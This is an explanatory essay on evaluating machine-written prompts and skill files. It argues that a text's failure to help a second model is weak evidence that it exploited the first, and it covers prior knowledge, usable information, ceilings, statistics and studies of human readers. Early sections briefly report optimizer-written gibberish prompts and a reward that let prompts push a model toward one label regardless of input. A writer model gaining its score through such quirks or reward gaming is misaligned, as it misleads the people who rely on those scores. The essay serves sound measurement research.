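# Why a generated text's failure to help a second reader need not mean it exploits the first

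## The second-reader test and what a failure can mean

Language models often write text meant to help a reader do something, such as a prompt that precedes a batch of questions, an explanation of a method, a summary of a long file, or instructions for an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). One way to score such a text, regardless of how well it reads, is to give it to a reader and measure the reader's success rate on a set of tasks. Developers use these scores to pick the best of many candidate texts and as the reward when they train a model to write.

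The second-reader test checks a text produced by this process by giving it to a different reader and seeing whether it helps that reader too. If it doesn't, that is usually not enough to conclude that the text exploited the first reader.

### Writer, readers and gain

The writer is the model or person that produces the text. The first reader is the model or person whose task success was used to train the writer, or to select or score the text. A second reader is any other model or person who receives the text. A reader's no-text baseline is its score on the same tasks without the text, and its gain is its score with the text minus that baseline. A positive gain for a second reader is called transfer, and a gain that is near zero or negative is a failed transfer.

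Suppose a note gives three facts about a town library: loans last 21 days, cards expire after two years, and the building closes on Wednesdays. A quiz has 20 questions, 12 of which depend on those facts. Reader A knows nothing about the library and gets 8 right without the note (40%) and 19 with it (95%), a gain of 55 percentage points. Reader B, who has already read the library's website, gets 19 right with or without the note, a gain of zero.

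By the definitions, this is a failed transfer, although nothing is wrong with the note. Its facts are true, and A improved by learning them. But B's two scores would be the same if the note had been a meaningless string that somehow caused A to give the right answers.

### Why anyone asks a second reader

Meaningless strings can help a language model give right answers. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens (word fragments) for a language model that stayed fixed. The network was rewarded when the language model did well at tasks such as sorting sentences into positive and negative. On one standard sentiment test, the five-token prompts reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for a human-written prompt. The best prompts were mostly gibberish. One of them, for rewriting a sentence with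 the opposite sentiment, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When the researchers forced the network to write fluent prompts instead, the rewriting got worse.

Deng and colleagues also describe a cruder danger. If the reward is only the probability the reader gives to the right label, the writer may find prompts that push the reader towards one label whatever the input. Deng and colleagues redesigned the reward to prevent this.

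Trying a text on a second reader seems a natural way to check whether it exploits the first. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for models that answer questions about images, and argued that prompts built on "target-specific quirks" would not transfer to another model. When they moved three tuned prompts to a fourth model, all three beat a prompt that a rival method had tuned directly on that model, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. They took this as evidence against quirks. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) draws the same inference from instruction files developed by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Six other models gained roughly 35 to 44 points from the files, and the paper concludes that they encode "reusable task structure rather than model-specific artifacts".

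In both arguments, quirks are ruled out because they would have made the transfer fail, and it did not fail. This is reasonable to the extent that quirks do make transfers fail. Inferring quirks from a failed transfer requires the much stronger premise that only quirks make transfers fail, and the library note is a counterexample to that premise.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation is a gain that comes from quirks in how the first reader responds to wording, not from information in the text about the task. This definition concerns only the cause of the first reader's gain, not the effect on a second reader, which distinguishes exploitation from two things that are easily confused with it.

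Reader-specificity means only that a text helps some readers and not others. The library note is reader-specific and exploits nobody. Several models may also share a quirk, especially if their training data overlap, so a text that exploits the quirk in one model can still help the others.

A text may also fail to help a second reader because it is strange. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two small models to guide a search for garbled versions of ordinary passages. The passages described invented entities, so no model could answer questions about them from memory. Five other models answered 80% of the questions correctly on average from the garbled passages, compared with 98% from the originals and 54% from versions with shuffled words and stray symbols. A person could make little of the garbled text, but it still contained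 information about the task, so the models' success was not exploitation in the sense defined above.

With exploitation pinned down, a failed transfer has at least six possible explanations, and several can hold at once:

- Prior knowledge: the second reader could already recall, infer or look up what the text says, as when an instruction file restates documentation that the reader can open for itself.
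- Ceiling: the second reader's no-text baseline is so near its best attainable score that no text could add much, which is why some researchers divide the gain by the room left (normalised gain).
- Format or delivery: the text reached the second reader cut short, in the wrong place, or in a layout that it cannot use.
- Fitted text: the content is true and useful but answers needs that the first reader has and the second lacks, a possibility that *WikiSkill* (2026) captures in its contrast between "general procedures" and "model-specific workarounds".
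- Sampling noise: the test used too few tasks or runs, and a real gain came out as zero or as a loss.
- Exploitation: the first reader's gain came from its quirks, and the second reader does not share them.

### Failed transfer among texts nobody suspects

How strongly a failure suggests exploitation depends on how often texts that exploit nobody also fail. The best available figures come from research on agent skills, which are short instruction files that an agent loads before it starts work. They usually summarize lessons from earlier attempts.

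*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of five writers with each of six readers in five domains: simulated household chores, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and tool calling. Each reader first attempted a set of practice tasks. A writer condensed the record of those attempts into one skill of at most 3,000 characters, and the same reader then attempted new tasks with the skill in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request). Averaged over three runs, the skill lowered the reader's score in 25% of the 150 combinations of writer, reader and domain. The rate was 13% for both spreadsheets and software repair, and 47% for household chores.

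Each skill came from the runs of the same reader that later used it, so this is not strictly a second-reader test. If anything, that makes the 25% more striking, because a digest of a reader's own successes and mistakes should suit that reader better than a digest of someone else's. The writer and reader were the same model in 25 of the pairings, and five of those were also negative. The procedure kept whatever skill the writer produced, without choosing among candidates by score, so it did not reward writers for finding quirks and there was no obvious way for exploitation to arise.

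Huang and colleagues did run a smaller test with true second readers, on spreadsheets. GPT-5.4-mini had written a skill from the runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six readers, and in the main experiment that skill raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 3.16 points. The same skill lowered the score of GPT-5.4, the strongest reader, by 2.0 points. A skill that GPT-5.4-mini had written from GPT-5.4's runs helped all six readers, by between 1.8 and 9.5 points. An investigator who saw only the first skill's results might well have claimed that the skill exploited Qwen3.5-9B.

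*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger cross-model matrix. GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the skills, drawing on runs from six source models. The system refined each skill for up to eight rounds and kept the version with the best net effect on the source model, measured as tasks repaired minus tasks broken. The researchers then gave each skill to the five other models on four benchmarks, with 100 fresh tasks per benchmark. Of the 120 cross-model pairings, 30% showed a loss, 28% stayed level or gained up to 5 points, and 42% gained more than 5 points.

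Three features of the design affect how reliable those numbers are. First, skills that failed a quality check stayed in the matrix as blank texts with a change of zero. A blank can neither help nor harm a reader, so leaving the blanks out would raise the 30% and lower the 58%. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 120 pairings were blanks, the shares would become 36% and 50%. Second, the system selected skills by their effect on the first reader, so a few may exploit that reader, and the failure rate among those that don't could be somewhat lower. Third, the 120 pairings involve only 24 distinct skills, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 120 independent trials.

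Prompts show much the same pattern. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best automatically tuned prompt for each of seven models and tried it on the others, using 559 chess puzzles and three runs per pairing. Compared with a plain starting prompt, the transferred prompts improved results in 31 of 49 cross-model pairs, worsened them in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but hurt five of the seven other models. A prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a much weaker chess solver, helped all seven others.

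Failures can be large as well as frequent. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar with as few edits as possible. It scored them by F0.5, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives precision more weight. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 with the common starting prompt and 52.28 with a prompt tuned on itself. With the prompt tuned on Google's Gemini, its score fell to 23.64 because the model stopped making many needed corrections.

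Some kinds of text do far better. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), skills that moved between two models improved 11 of 12 configurations, by 4.2 points on average. In *CoEvoSkills*, all six of the additional models improved by a wide margin. The failure rate for honest texts therefore varies with the kind of text, the task and the pair of readers, so interpreting a failure requires the rate for a comparable setting.

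Each of these rates is partly noise. If a skill truly adds 5 points, repairing an average of 12.5 tasks in every 100 and breaking 7.5, a single test on 100 tasks would still show no gain or a loss about 15% of the time. Selection also biases the first reader's score upward, because a text chosen for that score was probably somewhat lucky. In Ma and colleagues' runs, the newest version of a skill in the eighth round changed accuracy by −3.1 points on average, while the best version so far changed it by +8.1, both measured on the tasks used to choose the best version. Some of that 8.1-point gain would disappear on new tasks even for the first reader, so the fair comparison for a second reader's gain is the first reader's gain on tasks not used for selection.

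### How far a failure should move the estimate

Bayes' rule turns these rates into the probability that a text exploits its first reader, given that it failed to transfer. The calculation assumes, for illustration, that 10% of texts exploit their first reader and that 80% of exploiting texts fail to transfer. It takes the failure rate of honest texts from the skill matrices.

On these assumptions, 100 of every 1,000 texts exploit the first reader, and 80 of those fail the second-reader test. If honest texts fail 30% of the time, the rate in Ma and colleagues' matrix when a failure means a loss, then 270 of the other 900 fail as well, and 80 of the 350 failures, or about 23%, involve exploitation. If a failure means any gain of 5 points or less, the honest rate rises to 58%, which gives 522 honest failures. The probability that a failed text is exploitative then drops to 80 in 602, or about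 13%.

More exploiting texts would also fail under the looser standard, so 80% is probably too low in the second case. This makes little difference, because even if every exploiting text failed, the answer would be 16%.

The table keeps the two assumptions fixed and changes only the borrowed rate.

| Source of the honest rate | What counts as a failure | Honest texts that fail | Probability that a failing text exploits |
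|---|---|---|---|
| *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* | no improvement | 8% | 52% |
| Huang and colleagues | a loss | 25% | 26% |
| Ma and colleagues | a loss | 30% | 23% |
| *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* | no improvement | 37% | 19% |
| Ma and colleagues | a gain of 5 points or less | 58% | 13% |
| Huang and colleagues | a gain of 5 points or less | 80% | 10% |

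In the bottom row, honest and exploiting texts fail equally often, so a failure doesn't help tell them apart. The 80% there comes from the study's full results, in which 30 of the 150 pairings gained more than 5 points. In the top row, honest texts nearly always transfer, so a failure is a serious warning, though the evidence for that rate is limited to 12 configurations.

The assumption that 80% of exploiting texts fail is also questionable, because it supposes that quirks are mostly specific to one model. Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts kept much of their effect when transferred among seven models from two families, and prompts from smaller models often worked as well or better on larger ones. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), researchers tuned 100 mostly unintelligible prompts on the model Vicuna and tested them on other models. On every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than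 half of the prompts produced responses that got the top score for answering the original, readable prompt. These results show that effects that depend on very odd wording can transfer between models, but they don't prove exploitation, because an unreadable string may carry content. If only 40% of exploiting texts and 30% of honest texts failed, a failure would raise the probability of exploitation from 10% to about 13%.

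The same assumption also determines how reassuring a success is. If the figure is 80%, a text that transfers has about a 3% chance of exploiting the first reader, but if it is 40%, the chance is almost 9%, barely below the starting probability.

The 10% prior is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With the 80% and 30% figures, a failed transfer multiplies the odds of exploitation by about 2.7, whatever the prior. Someone who started at 50% would end at 73%. But the evidence for starting that high has to come from something other than the second reader, such as a test of whether the first reader's gain survives when the text is reworded.

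## Whether the second reader already knew the content

The library note didn't help reader B because B had already read the library's website. This kind of explanation is easy to miss when B is a language model, because nobody has a full list of what a model retains from its training, and an agent can also open files or search the web during a task.

If the second reader already knows everything in a text, their gain from reading it will be about zero whether the text is honest or exploits the first reader, so the result gives no evidence either way.

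### What a text is worth to a particular reader

Shannon's mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, regardless of who is reading. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted messages in code to illustrate the problem. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone else learns almost nothing from them.

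Their alternative, usable information, counts only what a given reader can extract. It represents the reader as a set V of prediction rules. Each rule takes a text, or no text, and gives a probability to every possible answer. If a rule gives the right answer probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 2 bits when p is 1/4.

Let T be the text and Y the right answer, with averages running over many pairs of the two. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can reach without the text, and H_V(Y | T) is the lowest it can reach with the text. The usable information is the difference:

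I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T)

V-usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible rule. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) added a version for single items, which is the surprise without the text minus the surprise with it.

Suppose the question is whether the library opens on Wednesdays, and the note says it doesn't. The table shows the note's value to each of five readers.

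| Reader | Probability of the right answer without the note | With the note | Value of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knows nothing about the library | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 bit |
| B has read the website | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| C cannot read the note's language | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| D remembers last year's opening hours | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.3 bits |
| E is fairly sure of the answer but misreads the note | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.6 bits |

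The note doesn't help B, who already knew its content, or C, who learned nothing from it. The two cases differ only in the no-text column. D gains the most because D started out wrong.

In theory the average value can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every V to include the option of ignoring the text. Real readers don't always manage to ignore a text, which is one reason a skill file can lower an agent's score.

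Usable information also differs from mutual information in that computation can create it. Decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the plans it describes, but it makes those plans easier to predict. Similarly, a summary that contains only facts from a file the reader already has can still be valuable if the reader couldn't have found or combined those facts itself. A reader with access to a source therefore doesn't necessarily know its content.

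Success rates are a coarse measure of how much a text tells a reader. If a text raises a reader's probability for the right answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.55 to 0.95, the reader picks the right answer with or without it. The reader's accuracy doesn't change, even though the text provided about 0.8 bits of information about the answer.

To make prior knowledge explicit, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to a reader that already has some other source K:

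I_V(T → Y | K) = H_V(Y | K) − H_V(Y | K, T)

Both terms include K, so the measure counts only what the text adds to K. Hewitt and colleagues needed this to study what the layers of a language model encode. The usual method scored a layer and a simpler baseline separately, then subtracted the baseline's score from the layer's. That undervalues a layer that holds only what the baseline lacks. In ELMo's second contextual layer, the usual method found 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the baseline, while the conditional method, which includes the baseline in both terms, found 0.20.

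The same mistake is possible with texts. A list of exceptions to a grammar rule looks poor if one reader gets only the list and another gets only the rule, but it may be what someone who already knows the rule needs. The reader should therefore keep its usual memory, files and tools in both the run with the text and the run without it.

What goes into K can change the verdict. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, scored explanations of answers to commonsense questions, such as where to keep mushrooms fresh. An explanation like "mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator" only combines the question with its answer. Two older metrics, based on how much an explanation improves a model's accuracy, gave such restatements high scores. When Chen and colleagues put the restatement into K, it scored low.

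Different models can also find different amounts of usable information in the same input. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on the same data and compared the values for each item. The values correlated above 0.80 between models on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

### Context files that repeat the documentation

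The clearest evidence on whether the second reader already knew the content comes from context files for coding agents. Developers put these files, often named AGENTS.md, in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code) to describe the project's layout, tools and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help.

The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from 11 popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular ones. Each agent attempted each task once per condition. An attempt succeeded if the agent's changes made all the tests pass.

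In one condition the repository had no context file. In another, each agent had written its own file beforehand, using the command and model recommended for that agent. The new tasks also had a third condition, which used the context files that the projects' developers had already supplied. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, machine-written file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, machine-written file | New tasks, developers' file |
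|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, the machine-written files lowered success by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, which was not significant either (p = 0.21), but they did significantly better than the machine-written ones (p = 0.038).

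A lack of room to improve is unlikely to explain the missing gain, since no agent solved more than 74% of the tasks. The agents also received the files and acted on them. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. The machine-written files raised the cost of a task by 20% or more, partly because the agents ran more tests and explored more of the code.

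Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the machine-written files mostly repeated existing documentation. To check, they let the agents write the files and then deleted the documentation, including every .md file, the example code and the contents of the docs folder. With the documentation gone, the machine-written files improved performance by 2.7% on average. They also outperformed the developers' files, which had done better in the earlier comparison.

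The readers were the same models as before, doing the same kind of tasks, but the information they could find elsewhere in the repository had changed. Someone who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that the files contained nothing useful, but the second suggests that they contained something useful.

But the effect is small, and some of the apparent swing comes from a change in which agents were tested. Gloaguen and colleagues left Claude Code out of the deletion experiment because of its cost, and its success rate on the new tasks had fallen by 8 points with the machine-written file. With the same file and the documentation in place, the other three agents gained an average of 0.2 points. If the 2.7% is also in percentage points, deleting the documentation increased that gain by about 2.5 points, much less than a comparison with the four-agent average of −2 would suggest.

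The study gives no significance test for the 2.7%. Three agents and 138 tasks make 414 attempts in each condition. At success rates around 55%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 3.5 points if all attempts are independent, and probably somewhat less here because both conditions use the same tasks. Chance could therefore produce a difference of this size. We would expect the two kinds of file to reverse order if the machine-written files summarized the documentation and the developers' files added to it, but the reversal could also be partly luck.

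With the documentation deleted, the agents could still read the code, use what they had learned about the project in training, or search the web, although web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested for memory by splitting the new tasks by whether the original fix came before or after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. They found no significant or consistent difference. However, the share of tasks from before the cutoff was 40% for GPT-5.2, 17% for Sonnet 4.5, and 12% for each of the other two models, or only about 17 tasks. The split also tests memory of the fix more than memory of the project, since a model may know an old project well even if the fix is new.

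In one smaller comparison in the study, a true second-reader test, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder received files that the two stronger agents had written. The two models performed about 2% better with these files than with their own on SWE-bench Lite, and about 3% worse on the new tasks. No one had selected any of the files based on how well a reader scored with them, so it is hard to attribute this mixed result to exploitation.

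Success rates may also miss part of what a context file does. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents* (2026) reports no detectable improvement in correctness on three Python repositories, though the uncertainty leaves room for a benefit of about 10 points. But one way of supplying the context did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. A text might still save a reader some searching, even if the reader could have found everything in it without help.

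### Controls for prior knowledge

The simplest control is to test both readers without the text. If the second reader scores high, it may have had little to learn. A low or middling score is less informative, because two readers can have the same score and know different things. Suppose a quiz has 20 items and a note answers the first ten. Reader A knows only the last ten answers and reader B knows only the first ten, so both score 50% without the note. The note raises A's score to 100% but leaves B's at 50%.

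A pretest checks whether the second reader already knew the content by asking about it directly, before the reader sees the text. It should include an "I do not know" option so that the reader doesn't have to guess. On a four-choice test, a reader that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. The main drawback of a pretest is that someone has to write a question for each important claim in the text.

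On a pretest of what the reader already knows, a language model may guess, or decline to answer questions it could have worked out. Adding a few questions about invented facts, which no reader could know, helps detect guessing. If a model answers most of those, its other answers are weak evidence of what it knows. The pretest should also give the reader the same tools as the real task, or it will measure only recall and miss anything the reader could look up. A model can take the pretest in a separate session so that it doesn't carry the questions into the real task, but human readers will remember them and may pay more attention to the answers when they read the text.

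The pretest, or a set of no-text runs, then separates the items the second reader knew from those it didn't. Suppose a text raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on unknown items and has no effect on known ones. On 200 items, a first reader for whom 180 are unknown gains 27 points overall. A second reader for whom only 20 are unknown gains 3 points, which looks like a failed transfer even though the text raised both readers' success rates on unknown items by the same amount.

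This split is the most useful of the controls because it can also provide evidence against the prior-knowledge explanation. If the second reader gains nothing on items it clearly didn't know, the failure needs another explanation. But when the reader already knows most of the content, few items are left to test. If the text raises success on 20 unknown items from 10% to 40%, the standard error of that gain is about 13 points, so the full test may need several hundred items to leave enough unknown ones. The unknown items are also likely to be harder than the rest, and a text that states a fact may not be enough to solve them.

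Another approach is to use content that the reader can't have memorized, such as invented facts, private documents or events after its knowledge cutoff. Duan and colleagues, for example, wrote their test passages about invented entities. This takes more work, because someone has to create both the material and the tasks.

If the content is new, the second reader can't recall it but may still infer it. A reader that has never heard of an invented library could still guess that it lends books for two to four weeks. A reader with web search can look up recent events, and it may guess what private documents contain because they often resemble public ones. New content also requires a new text. A good result would show that the writer can produce texts that help several readers, but not that the original text didn't exploit its first reader.

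The last control is to remove the competing source, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with the documentation. This keeps the original text and readers, and directly tests whether the text was redundant. However, each reader has to repeat the tasks with and without the text, and Gloaguen and colleagues left out Claude Code because of the cost. Nobody can delete a model's memory in the same way. The deletion may also remove information that the text never covered, which makes the tasks harder and leaves more room for any text to help.

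### Missed items that improve on their own

Sorting items by whether a reader knew them introduces an error that can look like a large effect. Suppose a reader has an even chance of answering each of 100 items correctly. In a first run without the text, it misses about 50 of them. If an investigator labels those 50 "unknown" and runs them again, still without the text, the reader will get about 25 right. Its score on the "unknown" items rises from 0% to about 50%, even though it never saw the text.

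This is regression to the mean. The investigator picked the items partly because the reader was unlucky on them, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. On the 50 items that the reader got right, its score falls from 100% to 50%. A useless text would therefore seem to improve the reader's answers on the items it had missed and worsen them on the rest.

Most readers are less erratic, but the bias remains. Suppose that out of 100 items a reader always gets 40 right, always misses 40 and has an even chance on the other 20. A single sorting run would label as unknown the 40 it always misses and about 10 that it missed by chance. On a second run the reader gets about five of those 50 right, so a text with no effect would appear to raise accuracy on them by 10 points.

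The remedy is to use separate runs for sorting and scoring. The investigator uses one set of no-text runs to decide which items count as unknown, discards those scores, and then runs the unknown items again, both with and without the text. In the example, the reader would score about 10% in both new conditions, so the measured gain would correctly be zero.

Repeating the sorting run also helps. If "unknown" means that the reader missed an item five times out of five, an item with an even chance gets that label one time in 32. On average, fewer than one of the 20 uncertain items would be labeled unknown. The fresh no-text runs are still necessary because the reader will have a small chance of getting some items right.

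Turning off random sampling doesn't remove the problem. A model may then repeat the same mistake whenever it sees exactly the same question, so a second run without the text could show no change. But adding any text changes the input, which may be enough to flip a borderline answer in either direction. A placebo text, similar in length and style but without the useful content, can help measure this effect.

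### What knowledgeable people gain from explicit texts

Research on human readers also raises the possibility that a text which spells everything out serves knowledgeable readers worse than a sparser one. McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) had students read one of four versions of a text. The versions differed in how clearly neighbouring sentences connected and how clearly the whole text held together. Readers who knew little about the subject did better with a coherent text, while readers who knew a lot did better with a minimally coherent one.

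The researchers' explanation was that gaps in the text force knowledgeable readers to work out the missing links, which deepens their understanding. This pattern, now known as the reverse cohesion effect, appeared mainly in tasks that require deeper understanding, such as problem-solving and inference, and less in recalling what the text said.

In a later experiment with 143 college students, the sparser text helped only knowledgeable readers with weaker comprehension skills. Skilled readers with high knowledge did better with the more cohesive text. A second reader's reaction to an explicit text may therefore depend on the reader's comprehension skill as well as its knowledge.

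*Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) lists three patterns in the earlier experiments on deeper understanding. In some comparisons, coherence made no difference. In others, knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser text and novices showed no effect. The two groups benefited from opposite versions only in the third pattern.

A larger study found little sign of the effect. McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, tested 511 high school students on either ecosystems or women's suffrage and randomly assigned them more or less cohesive texts. On ecosystems, students averaged 46.1% with the more cohesive texts and 45.3% with the less cohesive ones. On women's suffrage, the averages were 33.9% and 34.4%.

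Prior knowledge strongly predicted the scores, but it didn't significantly change the effect of cohesion on either topic (p = 0.87 and p = 0.33). Cohesion became a significant predictor for women's suffrage in the best-fitting model, after the researchers added their measures of reading skill and knowledge. This is weak evidence of an effect, since cohesion had none when they entered it alone and none on the other topic.

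The studies may disagree partly because they made different changes to their texts. McCarthy and colleagues added or removed connecting words and repeated terms. According to Long and colleagues, the earlier experiments also added headings, explanations and links to familiar ideas. Those additions give novices information that experts already have, so prior knowledge should matter more. McCarthy and colleagues also note that they didn't check whether their changes were relevant to the test questions.

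The broader evidence, which covers teaching methods as well as texts, suggests the effect is real. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) combined 176 results from 60 studies of the expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps beginners hinders more advanced learners. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, low-knowledge students learned more with high support, by about 0.51 standard deviations, and high-knowledge students learned more with low support, by about 0.43. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

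Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain such results where researchers randomly assigned students to the two kinds of instruction, because students with unluckily low pretest scores will tend to improve under either kind. How researchers divide students by knowledge can still hide an effect. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* attributes some null results to splitting students at the median pretest score, which reduces statistical power and may produce groups that hardly differ.

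It is harder to say that knowledge itself causes the reversal, because students who know more about a subject may also be older, more motivated or better readers. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (Rey and Fischer, 2013) observed that nobody had tested the effect by giving people expertise experimentally. A related experiment is easier with language models, because an investigator can add or remove a source while keeping the reader the same. The deletion experiment on context files has this strength, although its effect was small.

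More knowledge doesn't always reduce the benefit of help. In *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture*, training learners to combine text and pictures improved recall only for those with enough prior knowledge, and was useless or even harmful for the others. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (2026) describes the research on who benefits from support as contradictory. A second reader may therefore fail to gain because it knows too little to use the text. In that case, a low no-text baseline wouldn't be evidence that the content could help it.

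These findings make it unwise to treat a second reader's loss as stronger evidence of exploitation than a zero gain. If a knowledgeable second reader does somewhat worse with a text, the reason could be that it repeats what they already know. But the human experiments mostly compare one kind of text or teaching with another, so they don't show that experts would have done better with no text at all. The context-file study did compare agents with and without the files, and the machine-written files added work for the agents without significantly reducing their success.

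An apparent reversal can also come from the scoring scale. In *Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* (2026), visual aids seemed to affect high- and low-performing children differently on the easier problems. The high performers averaged 9.0 out of 10 with the aids and 9.5 without them, and the researchers attributed the difference between the groups to a ceiling effect.

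## Ceilings, and how to compare gains from different starting points

The high performers in the arithmetic study averaged 9.5 out of 10 without visual aids, so no aid could have raised their average by more than half a point. A second reader that starts near the top of a test also has little room to gain. It may start high because it already knows the material, because it is good at working out answers, or because the questions are easy. Whether its gain is really smaller than that of a reader that started lower depends on how one measures gains.

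### Headroom, ceilings and floors

Headroom is the difference between a reader's score without the text and the best score it could reach. If the maximum is 100%, a reader that scores 95% without the text has 5 points of headroom, so it can't show a 20-point gain however good the text is. One agent starts at 85.9% on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, so it can gain at most 14.1 points.

Most gains fall well short of that limit. A text that corrects a third of a reader's wrong answers raises a reader at 40% to 60%, but a reader at 95% only to 96.7%. With 200 answers in each condition, the standard error of the second gain is about 2 points, which is larger than the gain.

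The best reachable score may also be lower than 100%. Some items are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and a time limit may stop an agent before it finishes. *Beyond normalized gain* (Christman, Miller and Stewart, 2024) uses a revised method of scoring a physics test, which omits one question because experts don't answer it consistently. Learning Subwiki's *Normalized gain score* recommends using the score experts can reliably achieve as the maximum. If the reader is a language model, an investigator can estimate its ceiling by giving it all the relevant reference material and plenty of time, then seeing where its score levels off. Two readers may have different ceilings on the same test, for instance if one is slow and often runs out of time.

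A floor hides gains in the same way. If a task requires three facts and a text supplies two of them, a reader that knew none will fail both with and without the text. Long tasks make this worse. An agent with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right completes the whole task about 0.1% of the time. A text that raises that chance to 60% brings the success rate only to 0.6%. For an agent that starts at 90% per step, a smaller improvement to 95% raises the success rate from 35% to 60%.

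On multiple-choice tests, the floor is roughly the score from guessing, though people with firm misconceptions may do worse. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, notes that students can score below the 20% guessing level on a five-choice mechanics test because its wrong answers are so tempting. A text that made those students doubt a false belief would teach them something but might barely raise their scores.

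### One text and two readers

Suppose a text raises reader A from 40% to 60% and reader B from 80% to 86%, with 200 independent answers from each reader in each condition. We divide each gain by its standard error to get a z-score, which helps us judge whether the gain could be due to chance. By the usual convention, a z-score above 1.96 is statistically significant.

If a reader's success rates are p₀ without the text and p₁ with it, and there are n answers in each condition, then

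standard error of the gain = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

- For A, this is √(0.24/200 + 0.24/200) = 0.049, so z = 0.20/0.049, or about 4.1.
- For B, this is √(0.16/200 + 0.1204/200) = 0.037, so z = 0.06/0.037, or about 1.6.

Only A's gain is significant. The gains differ by 14 points, with a standard error of √(0.049² + 0.037²) = 0.062. That gives a z-score of about 2.3, so in percentage points the text helped A significantly more than B.

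Percentage points are only one way to measure a gain. Another is the change in log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are 0 at 50%, 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%, and they keep rising without limit as p approaches 100%. A's odds go from 0.67 to 1.5 and B's from 4 to 6.14, which gives these gains:

- A: ln(1.5) − ln(0.67) = 0.41 − (−0.41) = 0.81
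- B: ln(6.14) − ln(4) = 1.82 − 1.39 = 0.43

The squared standard error of each log-odds value is approximately 1/[np(1 − p)]. The four squared errors add up to 1/48 + 1/48 + 1/32 + 1/24.08 = 0.114, so the standard error of the difference between the gains is 0.34. The difference is 0.38, which gives a z-score of only about 1.1.

A third measure, normalised gain, divides the gain by the headroom. If the maximum score is 100%, it equals the share of a reader's wrong answers that the text removes. Reader A gains 20 of 60 possible points, or 0.33, and reader B gains 6 of 20, or 0.30.

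| Measure | A's gain | B's gain | z-score of the difference | Score B would need to match A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 6 | 2.3 | 100% |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1.1 | 90% |
| Normalised gain | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 86.7% |

The last column explains the disagreement. B would have needed a perfect score to match A's gain in percentage points, but it was less than a point short of matching A's normalised gain.

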